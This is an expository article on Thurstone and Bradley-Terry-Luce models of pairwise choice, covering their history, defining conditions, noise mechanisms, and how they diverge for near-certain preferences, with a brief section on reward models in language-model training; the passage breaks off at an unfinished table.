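# Thurstone and Bradley-Terry-Luce models of pairwise choice, and whether preference probabilities can reach zero or one

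## What a model of pairwise choice describes

A model of pairwise choice is a statistical model of how people answer when asked which of two things they prefer, or which is heavier, better written or more serious. Such models are needed because a person who meets the same pair twice may choose differently the second time. Psychologists and statisticians have worked with them for about a century. Chess federations use them to rate players, and developers of AI language models now use them to learn what people want from a machine's answers. Two families of models dominate, and both turn a record of choices into a numerical scale. In Thurstone's models, the impression an object makes on the chooser fluctuates according to the normal distribution (the bell curve). In the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, every object has a positive strength, and the odds of choosing one object over another equal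 the ratio of their strengths.

### Three drinks and a judge who wavers

Suppose a judge tastes coffee, tea and cocoa in pairs, a hundred times for each pair, and must name a favourite every time. She picks coffee over tea 60 times, tea over cocoa 75 times, and coffee over cocoa 82 times. Ranking the drinks as coffee, tea, cocoa gives the right order but leaves out how often she picked each drink over another, so it doesn't show that she only slightly prefers coffee to tea. A model of pairwise choice is meant to keep that information.

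The basic quantity is the preference probability p(a,b), the probability that the chooser picks a when offered a and b. Since she has to pick one of them, p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. A pair comparison system is a finite set of objects together with a preference probability for each pair. The term comes from *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963), which also requires every preference probability to lie strictly between zero and one. This requirement can be dropped without changing the rest of the definition, and whether to keep it is disputed.

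A pair comparison system is only a list, and the list gets long: ten drinks make 45 pairs. A model replaces it with one number per object, the object's scale value s, and a single rule for getting from scale values back to probabilities:

p(a,b) = F(s(a) − s(b)).

The function F is the link function. It increases with the difference, equals one half when the difference is zero, and treats the two objects alike, so that F(−x) = 1 − F(x). Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, writes both families in this one form: a normal cumulative distribution function for F gives Thurstone's model in its simplest version, and the logistic function gives BTL. (Many statisticians use "link function" for the inverse, which runs from probabilities to differences. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, set out the two models in that direction.)

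The formula depends only on differences between scale values, so adding 5 to every value changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no natural zero. Cattelan points out that two people can give identical answers to every comparison even if one likes all the objects and the other dislikes them all.

Such a model rules out many patterns of preference. Ten drinks have 45 preference probabilities but only nine independent differences of scale value, and with three drinks any two of the probabilities determine the third. If the probabilities are 0.60 for coffee over tea and 0.75 for tea over cocoa, both models predict about 0.82 for coffee over cocoa, which matches the judge's record in this convenient example. No scale values in either model could fit a judge who picked coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and cocoa over coffee, each with probability 0.7. The three differences in scale value would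 all have to be positive, but they must add up to zero.

Strong preferences are easier to compare as odds than as probabilities, because probabilities close to zero or one differ only in their later decimals. The odds of a over b are p(a,b) divided by p(b,a), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In BTL, the log-odds are the scale value of a minus that of b.

| Preference probability | Odds | Log-odds | Expected exceptions in 1,000 choices |
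|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 500 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 6.91 | 1 |
| 1 | no finite value | no finite value | 0 |

Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 changes it by only 0.009 but cuts the number of exceptions by a factor of ten. On the log-odds scale, that step is more than twice as long as the step from 0.6 to 0.75, and the step from 0.999 to 1 is infinitely long.

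### Probability, frequency and a single answer

The 0.60 in the drinks example is an observed frequency, sixty choices out of a hundred. Nobody has observed the preference probability behind it. That probability might be 0.55 or 0.65, since the standard error of a frequency near 0.6 is about 0.05 with a hundred trials. A single answer of "coffee" could come from a judge who would always choose coffee or from one who chooses each drink half the time.

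A preference probability can also make sense for a pair with no observed frequency. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters compared versions 1 and 2 140 times and chose version 2 112 times, a frequency of 0.80. Nobody compared versions 3 and 4, but tasters would presumably choose between them if asked, and the BTL model that Bradley fits to the other five pairs implies a probability of about 0.62 that they would choose version 3. Even for versions 1 and 2, the pair with the most data, the fitted probability is 0.83 rather than 0.80, because the model fits all five pairs with one set of scale values.

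The literature blurs the distinction between relative frequencies and underlying probabilities. Suppes and Zinnes require every p to lie strictly between zero and one, but they also explain that p is generally the relative frequency with which a is preferred to b. Both cannot hold in a finite experiment, because a relative frequency can be exactly zero or one. If the judge picks coffee over cocoa ten times in ten, the relative frequency is one, and by their definition her answers would not form a pair comparison system. The restriction makes sense only as a claim about the underlying probabilities.

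A comparison is unanimous when every recorded answer for a pair is the same, such as ten out of ten. Unanimity is weak evidence that the preference probability is one. A judge who prefers an option with probability 0.95 still has about a 60% chance of choosing it ten times in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). More answers narrow the range of plausible probabilities, but no finite number can establish that the probability is exactly one.

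### One person or many

The variation described so far is within one person, but the same formulas can describe variation between people. Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) uses the same equation for a single observer who judges each pair many times (Case I) and a group of observers who each judge each pair once (Case II). For a single observer, Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of the scale, but for a group he called it an assumption, which he considered safe as long as prejudices for or against particular features do not split the group.

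A preference probability estimated from a group may not describe any individual in it. In a survey that Cattelan analyses, researchers asked 303 students in Vienna at which of six foreign business schools they would rather spend a semester, presenting the schools in pairs. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. A Thurstone model, with the undecided students split evenly between the two schools, gives a preference probability of 0.66 for London. Each student's choice might vary if the question were repeated. It is also possible that every student would always give the same answer, so that each individual probability is zero or one and 0.66 is only the share of students who prefer London. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because each student answered the London-Paris question only once.

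Pooling people's choices can also hide their individual preferences. In Bradley and Terry's original 1952 article, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet appeared in ten of a judge's comparisons. The first judge chose the diet-1 pork once in those ten comparisons, and the second chose it seven times. Together, the judges chose the three diets 8, 12 and 10 times, which is statistically indistinguishable from indifference. A test for disagreement between the judges gives a chi-square of about 8.5 on two degrees of freedom, which would occur by chance roughly once in seventy experiments. The test relies on large-sample theory and there were only thirty comparisons, but a single scale fitted to the pooled choices would still misdescribe both judges' tastes.

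The two readings differ most when a preference probability is one. For one person, this means that she would never choose the other option, whereas for a population it means that nobody in it ever would, which is a demanding condition for any population.

### How the two models arose

Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or the appeal of an opinion. Older laws of perception related judgments to physical magnitudes like weight. His own law left the magnitudes out, and Thurstone concluded in *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927) that no answer counts as correct and the data are just proportions of similar judgments. He replaced the physical magnitude with the discriminal process, his deliberately noncommittal name for the random momentary value that an object has in the chooser's mind.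 At almost the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo was working on chess tournaments in which some players meet more often than others. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes how Zermelo gave each player a strength, set the probability of winning equal to the player's share of the two strengths combined, and tried the method on the New York tournament of 1924. Zermelo's rule for the probability of winning is the BTL formula. He offered no argument for it, and his article, which most authors date to 1929 and Glickman to 1928, had little immediate effect.

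The subject then received little attention for some twenty-five years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at Zermelo's formula independently. Bradley came to the problem through taste testing, where it makes sense to present few samples at a time because palates tire. Lester Ford found the formula again in 1957. Glickman traces a brief citation of Zermelo to 1955, but according to *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes* (David and Edwards, 2001), the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser brought his article to statisticians' attention only in the mid-1960s. The model's longer name also includes the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 derived the formula from an axiom about choice in general, which states roughly that the relative chances of two options do not depend on what else is on offer. According to *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's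 Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977), Luce's own book already included a table in which his model and Thurstone's give virtually identical predictions for pairs.

### Reward models

The BTL formula may well be used most heavily today in training language models. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They use many such records to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single numerical score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction, which adds a small output layer to a language model to produce the score, then adjusts the whole network so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded choice. This loss depends only on the reward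 gap, the difference between the two scores. So the objects are responses, the scores are their scale values, and the link function is the logistic. The developers then use the reward model's scores to train the language model that people will talk to. Each training example lists a chosen response and a rejected one, which makes it a single answer in the sense above, and it looks the same whether the person barely preferred one response or could not imagine preferring the other.

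### Where the models part

The choice between the two families hardly matters for slight preferences, where probabilities are a little above one half. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Bradley found the same, and preferred his own model largely because it has more extensions. The choice matters more for near-certain preferences, because the two link functions approach one at different speeds. Models that agree to the second decimal place can still imply very different numbers of choices for the less preferred option.

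Neither standard form allows a certain preference, because the probability approaches one as the difference in scale values grows but doesn't reach it at any finite difference. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, give an example that is hard to reconcile with this. Alice usually chooses wine over beer but sometimes takes the beer. Offered beer or soda, she occasionally takes the soda. Offered wine or soda, she always takes the wine. Luce's model can represent that last fact only by giving soda a strength of zero, but then Alice could never choose soda over beer, which she sometimes does. Her behaviour seems ordinary. Whether it refutes the model depends on whether "always" means a preference probability of one or a long run of identical choices by someone who might still choose soda in the future.

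## Specifying the two models

The formula p(a,b) = F(s(a) − s(b)) defines preference probabilities in terms of scale values, which cannot be observed. BTL can also be defined by a condition on the preference probabilities themselves, from which one can prove that scale values exist. Suppes and Zinnes define it this way. They found no equally simple definition of this kind for Thurstone's models, though the simplest of those models has one that is nearly as good. The definitions below keep their requirement that no preference probability is zero or one, because otherwise some odds would be zero or infinite.

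### The multiplication condition

A pair comparison system is a BTL system if and only if odds multiply along every chain of three objects:

[p(a,b) / p(b,a)] × [p(b,c) / p(c,b)] = p(a,c) / p(c,a).

In the drinks example, the probabilities of 0.60 and 0.75 correspond to odds of 1.5 for coffee over tea and 3 for tea over cocoa. The odds of coffee over cocoa must then be 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.818. Anyone who knew the three probabilities could check this condition by multiplying the odds, without using a scale.

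The representation theorem states that every system meeting this condition has positive strengths v for which

p(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

The proof constructs the strengths. Pick any object a as a reference and give it any positive strength. Then give every other object b the strength

v(b) = v(a) × p(b,a) / p(a,b).

An object's strength relative to the reference is thus its odds against the reference, so the formula holds for every pair that includes a. It remains to check two other objects, b and c. When one strength is divided by the other, v(a) cancels:

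v(c) / v(b) = [p(c,a) / p(a,c)] × [p(a,b) / p(b,a)] = p(c,b) / p(b,c).

The last step is the multiplication condition, applied to the chain from c through a to b. Therefore

v(b) / (v(b) + v(c)) = 1 / (1 + v(c)/v(b)) = 1 / (1 + p(c,b)/p(b,c)) = p(b,c) / (p(b,c) + p(c,b)) = p(b,c),

because p(b,c) and p(c,b) add up to one. The converse takes one line. If such strengths exist, the odds of a over b are v(a)/v(b), the odds of b over c are v(b)/v(c), and v(b) cancels from their product.

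The strengths are unique up to a multiplier. If v and v′ give the same probabilities, then v(a)/v(b) and v′(a)/v′(b) both equal the odds of choosing a over b. So v′(a)/v(a) equals v′(b)/v(b), and this ratio is the same for every object. For example, strengths of 4.5 for coffee, 3 for tea and 1 for cocoa give the same probabilities as 45, 30 and 10.

Taking logarithms, with s(a) = ln v(a), gives the difference form:

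p(a,b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))).

This is the logistic link function. The product of odds along a chain becomes a sum of log-odds, and the free multiplier becomes a constant that can be added to every scale value.

The ratio of coffee's strength to cocoa's depends on the formula used, so a ratio of 4.5 doesn't mean that coffee is four and a half times as good. Suppes and Zinnes list six formulas that represent exactly the same BTL systems. One of them raises every strength to a power k before comparing, and with k = 2 the ratio is only about 2.1. The probabilities don't change, and the odds of choosing coffee over cocoa are 4.5 to 1 under all six formulas. Suppes and Zinnes hold that only computational convenience can decide between the formulas, though they see no sense in adding a parameter such as k without a psychological reason for it.

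The multiplication condition can also be written without division:

p(a,b) × p(b,c) × p(c,a) = p(b,a) × p(c,b) × p(a,c).

The left side is the probability that three independent choices run in a circle, with a over b, b over c and c over a. The right side is the probability of the opposite circle. BTL allows circular choices but makes the two directions equally likely (about 0.082 each for the drinks). *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) extends this rule to experiments in which some comparisons are missing. Suppose a judge compares only coffee with tea, tea with cocoa, cocoa with milk, and milk with coffee. No three drinks form a complete circle, so the three-object condition does not apply. The four drinks do form a circle, and BTL still requires the products in its two directions to be equal. If she compares only coffee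 with tea and cocoa with milk, there is no circle. Any answers would then fit the model, but they would not place coffee and tea relative to cocoa and milk.

### Thurstone's cases

Thurstone's models begin with a mechanism. The discriminal process of object a has mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), which Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. The chooser picks whichever object has the larger momentary value. The difference between the two values is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and a variance that depends on both dispersions and on the correlation r between the two fluctuations. The probability that the difference is positive is

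p(a,b) = N( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2rσ(a)σ(b)) ),

where N is the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable with mean zero and variance one. This is the law of comparative judgment in its complete form.

The complete form has too many unknowns to solve. With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair supplies one equation. If each pair also has its own correlation, there are as many correlations as equations, even before counting the scale values and dispersions. Thurstone's five cases deal with this mainly by adding restrictions. With one correlation for all pairs, 2n − 1 unknowns remain, since one object can serve as the origin and its dispersion as the unit. At least five objects are then needed, which give ten equations in nine unknowns. Case III sets the correlation to zero, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns, so four objects give six equations in six unknowns.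 Case IV approximates Case III when the dispersions differ only a little. Case V makes all dispersions equal and leaves n − 1 unknowns. Three objects then give three equations in two unknowns, and the extra equation makes it possible to test the model.

Thurstone had psychological reasons for setting the correlation to zero in some applications. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both handwriting samples, which makes the correlation positive. Contrast makes it negative, because a very fine sample makes its neighbour look worse. He expected contrast to be weak for complicated things like handwriting and strong for lifted weights or shades of grey.

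Case III leaves a great deal undetermined when there are only three objects. Suppes and Zinnes give an example in which two different sets of means and variances produce identical preference probabilities:

| Object | Mean, first solution | Variance, first solution | Mean, second solution | Variance, second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 13/72 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 2 | 203/72 |
| c | 5 | 3 | 6 | 437/72 |

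Both solutions give 0.718 for b over a, 0.910 for c over b and 0.977 for c over a. For c over a, the first solution divides a difference of 4 by √4 and the second divides a difference of 5 by √6.25, and both give 2. But c is four times as far from a as b is in the first solution and five times as far in the second, so the probabilities don't determine even the relative distances. Suppes and Zinnes knew of no exact account of what Case III does determine. Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, had given a partial one, showing that if four of the objects stand in certain relations, the whole scale is determined except for its origin and unit.

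Case V is much better behaved. With a common dispersion σ and a common correlation r, the law becomes

p(a,b) = N( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / (σ√(2(1 − r))) ).

The answers to comparisons can't reveal σ or r, because both merely stretch the unit of the scale. Yellott proves that all versions of Case V make the same predictions as the version with independent noise of variance one. A positive correlation common to all pairs amounts to one extra random quantity added to every object, such as the judge's mood, and a quantity added to both sides of a comparison can't change which side is larger. So Case V doesn't need independent fluctuations, although people often list independence among its assumptions. Choosing the unit so that the denominator equals one gives

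p(a,b) = N(s(a) − s(b)),

with scale values that are unique up to an added constant.

The use of ratios in BTL and differences in Thurstone's model is only a matter of notation. BTL can be written in logarithmic form, and Suppes and Zinnes also write Case V with the logarithm of a ratio inside N.

### Computing the third probability

Suppes and Zinnes define a Thurstone system by saying that suitable means and variances exist, because they see no simple equation between probabilities that could take the place of the multiplication condition. For Case V, Yellott states one that he describes as well known:

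p(a,c) = N[ N⁻¹(p(a,b)) + N⁻¹(p(b,c)) ].

Because N⁻¹ undoes N, Case V gives N⁻¹(p(a,b)) = s(a) − s(b) and N⁻¹(p(b,c)) = s(b) − s(c). Their sum is s(a) − s(c), and applying N to it gives p(a,c). Yellott calls such a rule for finding p(a,c) from the other two probabilities a triples function.

Conversely, any system that obeys the rule for every three objects satisfies Case V. Let a be the reference object, with s(a) = 0 and s(b) = N⁻¹(p(b,a)) for every other object b. The rule for the chain from b through a to c gives N⁻¹(p(b,c)) = N⁻¹(p(b,a)) + N⁻¹(p(a,c)). Since N⁻¹(p(a,c)) is the negative of N⁻¹(p(c,a)), the right side equals s(b) − s(c), as Case V requires. The triples function therefore characterises Case V as completely as the multiplication condition characterises BTL. It is less simple only because N⁻¹ has no elementary formula, which matters little in practice because its values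 can be found with a table or a computer.

Turning odds back into probabilities in the multiplication condition gives the triples function for BTL:

p(a,c) = p(a,b)p(b,c) / [p(a,b)p(b,c) + p(b,a)p(c,b)].

For the drinks this is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 0.818 again. The calculation in both models, step by step, is as follows:

| | BTL (log-odds) | Thurstone Case V (N⁻¹ of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
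| Coffee minus tea, from 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.253 |
| Tea minus cocoa, from 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.674 |
| Coffee minus cocoa, by addition | 1.504 | 0.928 |
| Preference probability, coffee over cocoa | 0.818 | 0.823 |

The two scales have different units but almost the same spacing. The gap between tea and cocoa is 2.71 times the gap between coffee and tea in BTL and 2.66 times in Case V.

Case III has no triples function, because the third probability also depends on the dispersions. If the first two probabilities stay at 0.60 and 0.75, but tea has a dispersion of 1 and coffee and cocoa each have a dispersion of 0.3, the probability of coffee over cocoa rises to 0.989. This is because most of the variation in the first two comparisons came from tea, which is absent from the third. With dispersions of 1 for coffee and cocoa and about 0.96 for tea, Case III gives 0.818, exactly the BTL value. Some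 data on three objects can therefore fit both Luce's model and a Thurstone model with unequal variances, a possibility that Adams and Messick had to leave open.

Very few systems are both BTL and Case V. Suppes and Zinnes mention the trivial one, in which every preference probability is one half, and pose finding the full list as an open problem. The only others are systems in which the objects fall into two groups, with indifference inside each group and the same preference probability for every pair that crosses between them. Both models fit these systems because two scale values are enough to describe them. If a lies strictly above b and b strictly above c, Case V always gives a higher p(a,c) than BTL does from the same p(a,b) and p(b,c), because the log-odds of N(x) grow faster than in proportion to x when x is positive.

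Every link function F has its own triples function, F[F⁻¹(p(a,b)) + F⁻¹(p(b,c))]. Yellott discusses a third model, published by the ethologist Richard Dawkins in 1969. In Dawkins's model each object has a threshold, lower for preferred objects, and a fluctuating level of excitation decides the choice. If the excitation passes only one threshold, the animal takes that object. If it passes both, the animal is equally likely to take either, and if it passes neither, the animal waits for the next fluctuation. When a is preferred to b and b to c, the triples function is p(a,c) = 1 − 2p(c,b)p(b,a), which gives 0.80 for the drinks. According to Yellott, all three models fit Dawkins's own pair comparison data very well, so a good fit to pairs is weak evidence for any one mechanism. In principle, though, triples can distinguish the models, because Yellott proves that two models of this kind allow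 the same pair comparison systems only if their link functions are identical apart from the unit.

Adams and Messick had already proved a result of this sort for BTL. Suppose the probabilities have the form v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)) and also depend only on the difference between some other scale values u. Write D for the function that turns u into v. The odds D(x)/D(y) then depend only on x − y, so that

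D(y + z) / D(y) = D(z) / D(0).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, D(x) = D(0)e^(kx) with k positive. Substituting one into the BTL formula gives the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−k(u(a) − u(b)))). Adams and Messick conclude that data fitting Case V can't fit Luce's model. But their argument assumes that the scale values range over all real numbers, and data from a finite set of objects can fit both models, as the system with two groups does.

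### Luce's axiom for larger sets

Luce's choice axiom concerns choices from sets of any size. Write P(a,T) for the probability that someone chooses a from the set T, and let S be a smaller set that lies inside T and contains a. When all choice probabilities lie strictly between zero and one, the axiom is

P(a,T) = P(a,S) × P(S,T),

where P(S,T) is the probability that the choice from T falls somewhere in S. The chooser might as well draw up a shortlist first and then choose from it, and the result must be the same whichever shortlist it is. (Luce added a second part for options that are never chosen over some alternative, which bears on whether to allow such probabilities at all.)

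Take a set T that contains a and b, apply the axiom to each of them with the shortlist {a,b}, and divide one equation by the other. P(S,T) cancels:

P(a,T) / P(b,T) = p(a,b) / p(b,a).

The odds between two options are therefore the same whatever else is on offer. For three options a, b and c, the pairwise odds are all ratios of the same three probabilities, P(a,T), P(b,T) and P(c,T), so the multiplication condition follows by cancellation. The strengths also determine choices from larger sets, where P(a,T) is v(a) divided by the sum of the strengths in T. For the drinks, with strengths 4.5, 3 and 1, a judge offered all three would choose coffee with probability 0.529, tea with 0.353 and cocoa with 0.118. The probability of choosing either coffee or tea is 0.882, and multiplying it by 0.60, the probability of choosing coffee over tea, again gives 0.529 for coffee.

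If a study contains only pairs, Luce's axiom by itself places no restriction on the choice probabilities, because the only smaller sets inside a pair hold a single object and the axiom reduces to p(a,b) = 1 × p(a,b). Alós-Ferrer and Mihm point out that neither the axiom nor the product rule for pairs implies the other, since the product rule does not restrict choices from larger sets. Someone who uses BTL for pairs is therefore committed to the product rule but not to Luce's claim about what happens when a third option appears.

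### Noise that produces the BTL formula

Luce's model has no discriminal processes, but Thurstone's mechanism can imitate it if the noise has a different distribution. Suppose each object's momentary value is s(a) + X(a), where the X's are independent and follow the double exponential distribution,

probability that X ≤ x = exp(−e^(−x)).

Its density has a single peak with a longer tail on the right. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that choices based on this noise satisfy the choice axiom for sets of any size. Yellott's proof, for a pair, begins by writing X(a) as −ln Y(a), where Y(a) is an exponential variable with mean one, and s(a) as ln v(a). The chooser picks a when

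ln v(a) − ln Y(a) > ln v(b) − ln Y(b),

which is the same as Y(a)/v(a) < Y(b)/v(b). Each side of this inequality behaves like the waiting time until an alarm goes off, when alarms come at random at the rate v. The probability that the alarm for a comes first is the integral, over all times t, of v(a)e^(−v(a)t) × e^(−v(b)t). The first factor is the density for an alarm from a at time t, and the second is the probability that b has stayed silent until then. The integral equals v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). With more objects there are more silent alarms to multiply in, and the denominator becomes the sum of all the strengths.

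A chooser who satisfies BTL for pairs need not have double exponential noise, because pair comparisons depend only on the distribution of the difference X(b) − X(a), and several kinds of noise can give the same distribution. Yellott cites an example, due to R. G. Laha, of independent noise that has logistic differences but is not double exponential, even after a change of sign. The formula for its characteristic function (the transform that specifies the distribution) fills at least a page, and nobody would propose it as a theory of choice, but it is a valid counterexample. Yellott proves that when an experiment includes choices among three objects as well as pairs, only double exponential noise gives Luce's model.

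For the normal distribution, by contrast, Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, each variable is normal too. Pair comparisons that fitted Case V perfectly would therefore imply normal noise, provided the noise is independent and differs between objects only by a shift. Thurstone seems to have taken this for granted nine years before Cramér's proof. Independence is essential because a shared mood with any distribution could be added to every object's value without changing any choice.

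Yellott conjectured that choices among three objects would identify the noise in every model of this type. A year later, in *On a Functional Equation Related to Thurstone Models* (1978), he disproved this by constructing two noise distributions, both wavy and implausible, that cannot be distinguished by any experiment with three objects. The counterexample did not affect the result for the double exponential.

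Two arguments lead to the double exponential distribution, and the first concerns how an impression forms. Suppose an object sends the chooser many small independent signals. If the signals add up, the central limit theorem makes their total approximately normal, and with equal variances the result is Thurstone's Case V. If only the strongest signal counts, the impression is the maximum of many independent quantities. After a suitable shift, the distribution of that maximum often approaches the double exponential, which gives BTL. However, the double exponential is only one of three possible limits for maxima, and signals with a firm upper bound, for instance, can lead to a different one. No one has checked either account against actual signals in a chooser's head, so the accounts help interpret the two models but give little reason to believe one over the other.

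Yellott's own argument starts from the menu. Offer someone a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. Then offer k identical cups of coffee, k identical cups of tea and k identical glasses of milk, of which she may still take only one. It seems reasonable that the probability of her taking coffee should not change. In a Thurstone model with separate noise for every cup, the best cup of coffee now competes with the best cup of tea and the best glass of milk, so the maximum of k noise terms replaces a single one. For the double exponential,

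[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−e^−(x − ln k)),

which is the same distribution moved up by ln k. All three drinks gain the same amount and the probabilities stay put. Yellott proves that no other noise distribution has this property. The maximum of k normal variables becomes less variable as k grows, so in Case V the favourite would gain from mere duplication. The argument is persuasive if each cup really gets its own independent noise. That is hard to believe of indistinguishable cups, which the judge would presumably see as equally attractive at any given moment.

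The asymmetry of the double exponential also matters when a chooser is asked for the worst object instead of the best. Suppose the chooser picks the object with the highest momentary value as best and the one with the lowest as worst. Luce showed that the two sets of choices can't both satisfy his axiom and agree on every pair unless all the objects are equally attractive. Yellott explains that looking for the lowest value reverses the noise distribution, and a reversed double exponential is no longer double exponential. The conflict disappears if the chooser reverses only the scale values and leaves the noise as it was. It never arises with pairs alone, because naming the worse of two objects also names the better.

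### Patterns that both models exclude

Many features of BTL and Case V depend only on their having an increasing link function. Suppes and Zinnes call a pair comparison system monotone if its objects have scale values such that

p(a,b) < p(c,d) if and only if s(a) − s(b) < s(c) − s(d).

Every BTL system and every Case V system is monotone, but many monotone systems are neither.

Monotone systems satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both at least one half, then p(a,c) is at least as large as the larger of the two. The proof uses only the order of the differences. A preference probability of one half corresponds to a difference of zero, so s(a) ≥ s(b) ≥ s(c). The difference s(a) − s(c) is the sum of s(a) − s(b) and s(b) − s(c). Neither is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each of them, and p(a,c) is therefore at least as large as both p(a,b) and p(b,c).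 In the drinks example, any monotone model must give a probability of at least 0.75 that coffee is preferred to cocoa, whatever its link function.

The related quadruple condition requires that if p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d). The first inequality implies s(a) − s(b) ≥ s(c) − s(d), which rearranges to s(a) − s(c) ≥ s(b) − s(d).

Case III can violate both requirements. Adams and Messick give an example with four objects, w, x, y and z, whose means are 1, 2, 0 and 0 and whose dispersions are 1, 3, 1 and 3. Against y, w is chosen with probability 0.760 and x with only 0.736. Against z the order is reversed, with 0.624 for w and 0.681 for x. No single scale with an increasing link function could produce this reversal. The example also violates strong stochastic transitivity, since x is chosen over w with probability 0.624 and w over y with 0.760, yet x is chosen over y with only 0.736.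 Object x has the highest mean, but its dispersion is so much larger than w's that it loses to y more often than w does.

Reliable violations of strong stochastic transitivity would therefore count against both BTL and Case V, and changing the link function would not make either model fit them. Allowing unequal dispersions might, but it would add the extra unknowns of Case III. If the data satisfy the condition, choosing between BTL and Case V requires the numerical values of the third probability as well as their order.

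## Computing predictions from slight to near-certain preferences

BTL measures differences between scale values in log-odds, and Case V measures them in standard deviations of the fluctuating difference between two objects. One Case V unit corresponds to 1.60 BTL units at a preference probability of 0.6, 1.71 at 0.9, 1.98 at 0.99 and 2.24 at 0.999. If this ratio were constant, the two models would make identical predictions.

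### Matching the two curves

Plotting both link functions on one axis requires a fixed conversion rate between their units, and several are reasonable. A rate of 1.596 logits per Case V unit gives the two curves the same slope at zero, so they almost coincide for the slightest preferences. *A New One-term Approximation to the Standard Normal Distribution* (2021) lists the largest gap between them as 0.0177. This occurs at a difference of about 1.7 Case V units, where the normal curve gives 0.957 and the logistic gives 0.940. A rate of 1.814 gives the two distributions the same variance, but increases the largest gap to about 0.023.

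*A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution* (Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2009) found that a rate of 1.702 minimizes the largest gap between the logistic and normal curves. That gap is 0.0095, at a difference of 0.57, where the logistic gives 0.725 and the normal 0.716. The curves cross at a difference of about 1.2, beyond which the normal is higher by at most 0.0094.

With a suitable unit, the probabilities predicted by the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry-Luce models for the same scale difference always differ by less than one percentage point. A hundred answers about one pair are too few to detect a gap this small. Near certainty, however, the same gap can mean that one model predicts ten times as many choices of the less preferred option as the other does.

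### The chance of an upset

An upset occurs when the chooser picks the object with the lower scale value. In BTL, a difference of d units gives an upset rate of 1/(1 + e^d). When d is large, this is close to e^(−d), so every additional 2.3 units divides the upset rate by about ten.

In Case V the upset rate at a difference of x is 1 − N(x), the area under the normal density φ to the right of x. To the right of x, the ratio t/x is greater than one, so multiplying the density by it can only increase the area:

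1 − N(x) < ∫ (t/x) φ(t) dt = φ(x)/x = e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)),

where the integral runs from x to infinity. This bound is also a good approximation for large x, and at x = 5 it is less than 4% too high. The exponent contains the square of the difference, so each further unit reduces the upset rate by a larger factor than the one before.

The table uses the rate of 1.702, which keeps the two curves as close as possible.

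| Difference in Case V units | Upset rate, Case V | Upset rate, BTL | BTL rate divided by Case V rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6.3 | 1 in 6.5 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 31 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 166 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 906 | 35 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 4,965 | 700 |

Going from 3 to 4 units divides the Case V upset rate by 43, and going from 4 to 5 divides it by 110. In BTL, both steps divide it by about 5.5. Neither rate reaches zero, though it would if the noise were bounded.

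A program that prints a preference probability of 1 for either model has rounded it. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, N(x) rounds to exactly one when x is above about 8.3, and the logistic does the same above about 37 BTL units. The upset rate is therefore better computed directly than by subtracting the preference probability from one.

Approximations need similar care. Bowling and colleagues bring the logistic curve to within 0.00014 of the normal one by replacing the difference x with 1.5976x + 0.07056x³. This is excellent for probabilities in the middle of the range, but at x = 3 the formula gives an upset rate of 0.00123 instead of 0.00135, and at x = 4.65 its upset rate is less than a third of the correct one.

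### Predicting the third probability

Whoever draws the curves chooses the exchange rate. The triples functions avoid this choice because they compute p(a,c) directly from p(a,b) and p(b,c).

When both given probabilities are 0.99, the odds in BTL are 99 for each step and 99 × 99 = 9,801 for a over c. The probability of an upset, which now means a choice of c over a, is therefore 1 in 9,802. In Case V, N⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and twice that is 4.653, so the probability of an upset is 1 − N(4.653), which is about 0.0000016, or 1 in 610,000. The next table gives the results for four strengths of preference.

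| p(a,b) and p(b,c) | p(a,c), BTL | p(a,c), Case V | Upsets per million, BTL | Upsets per million, Case V | Ratio of upset rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
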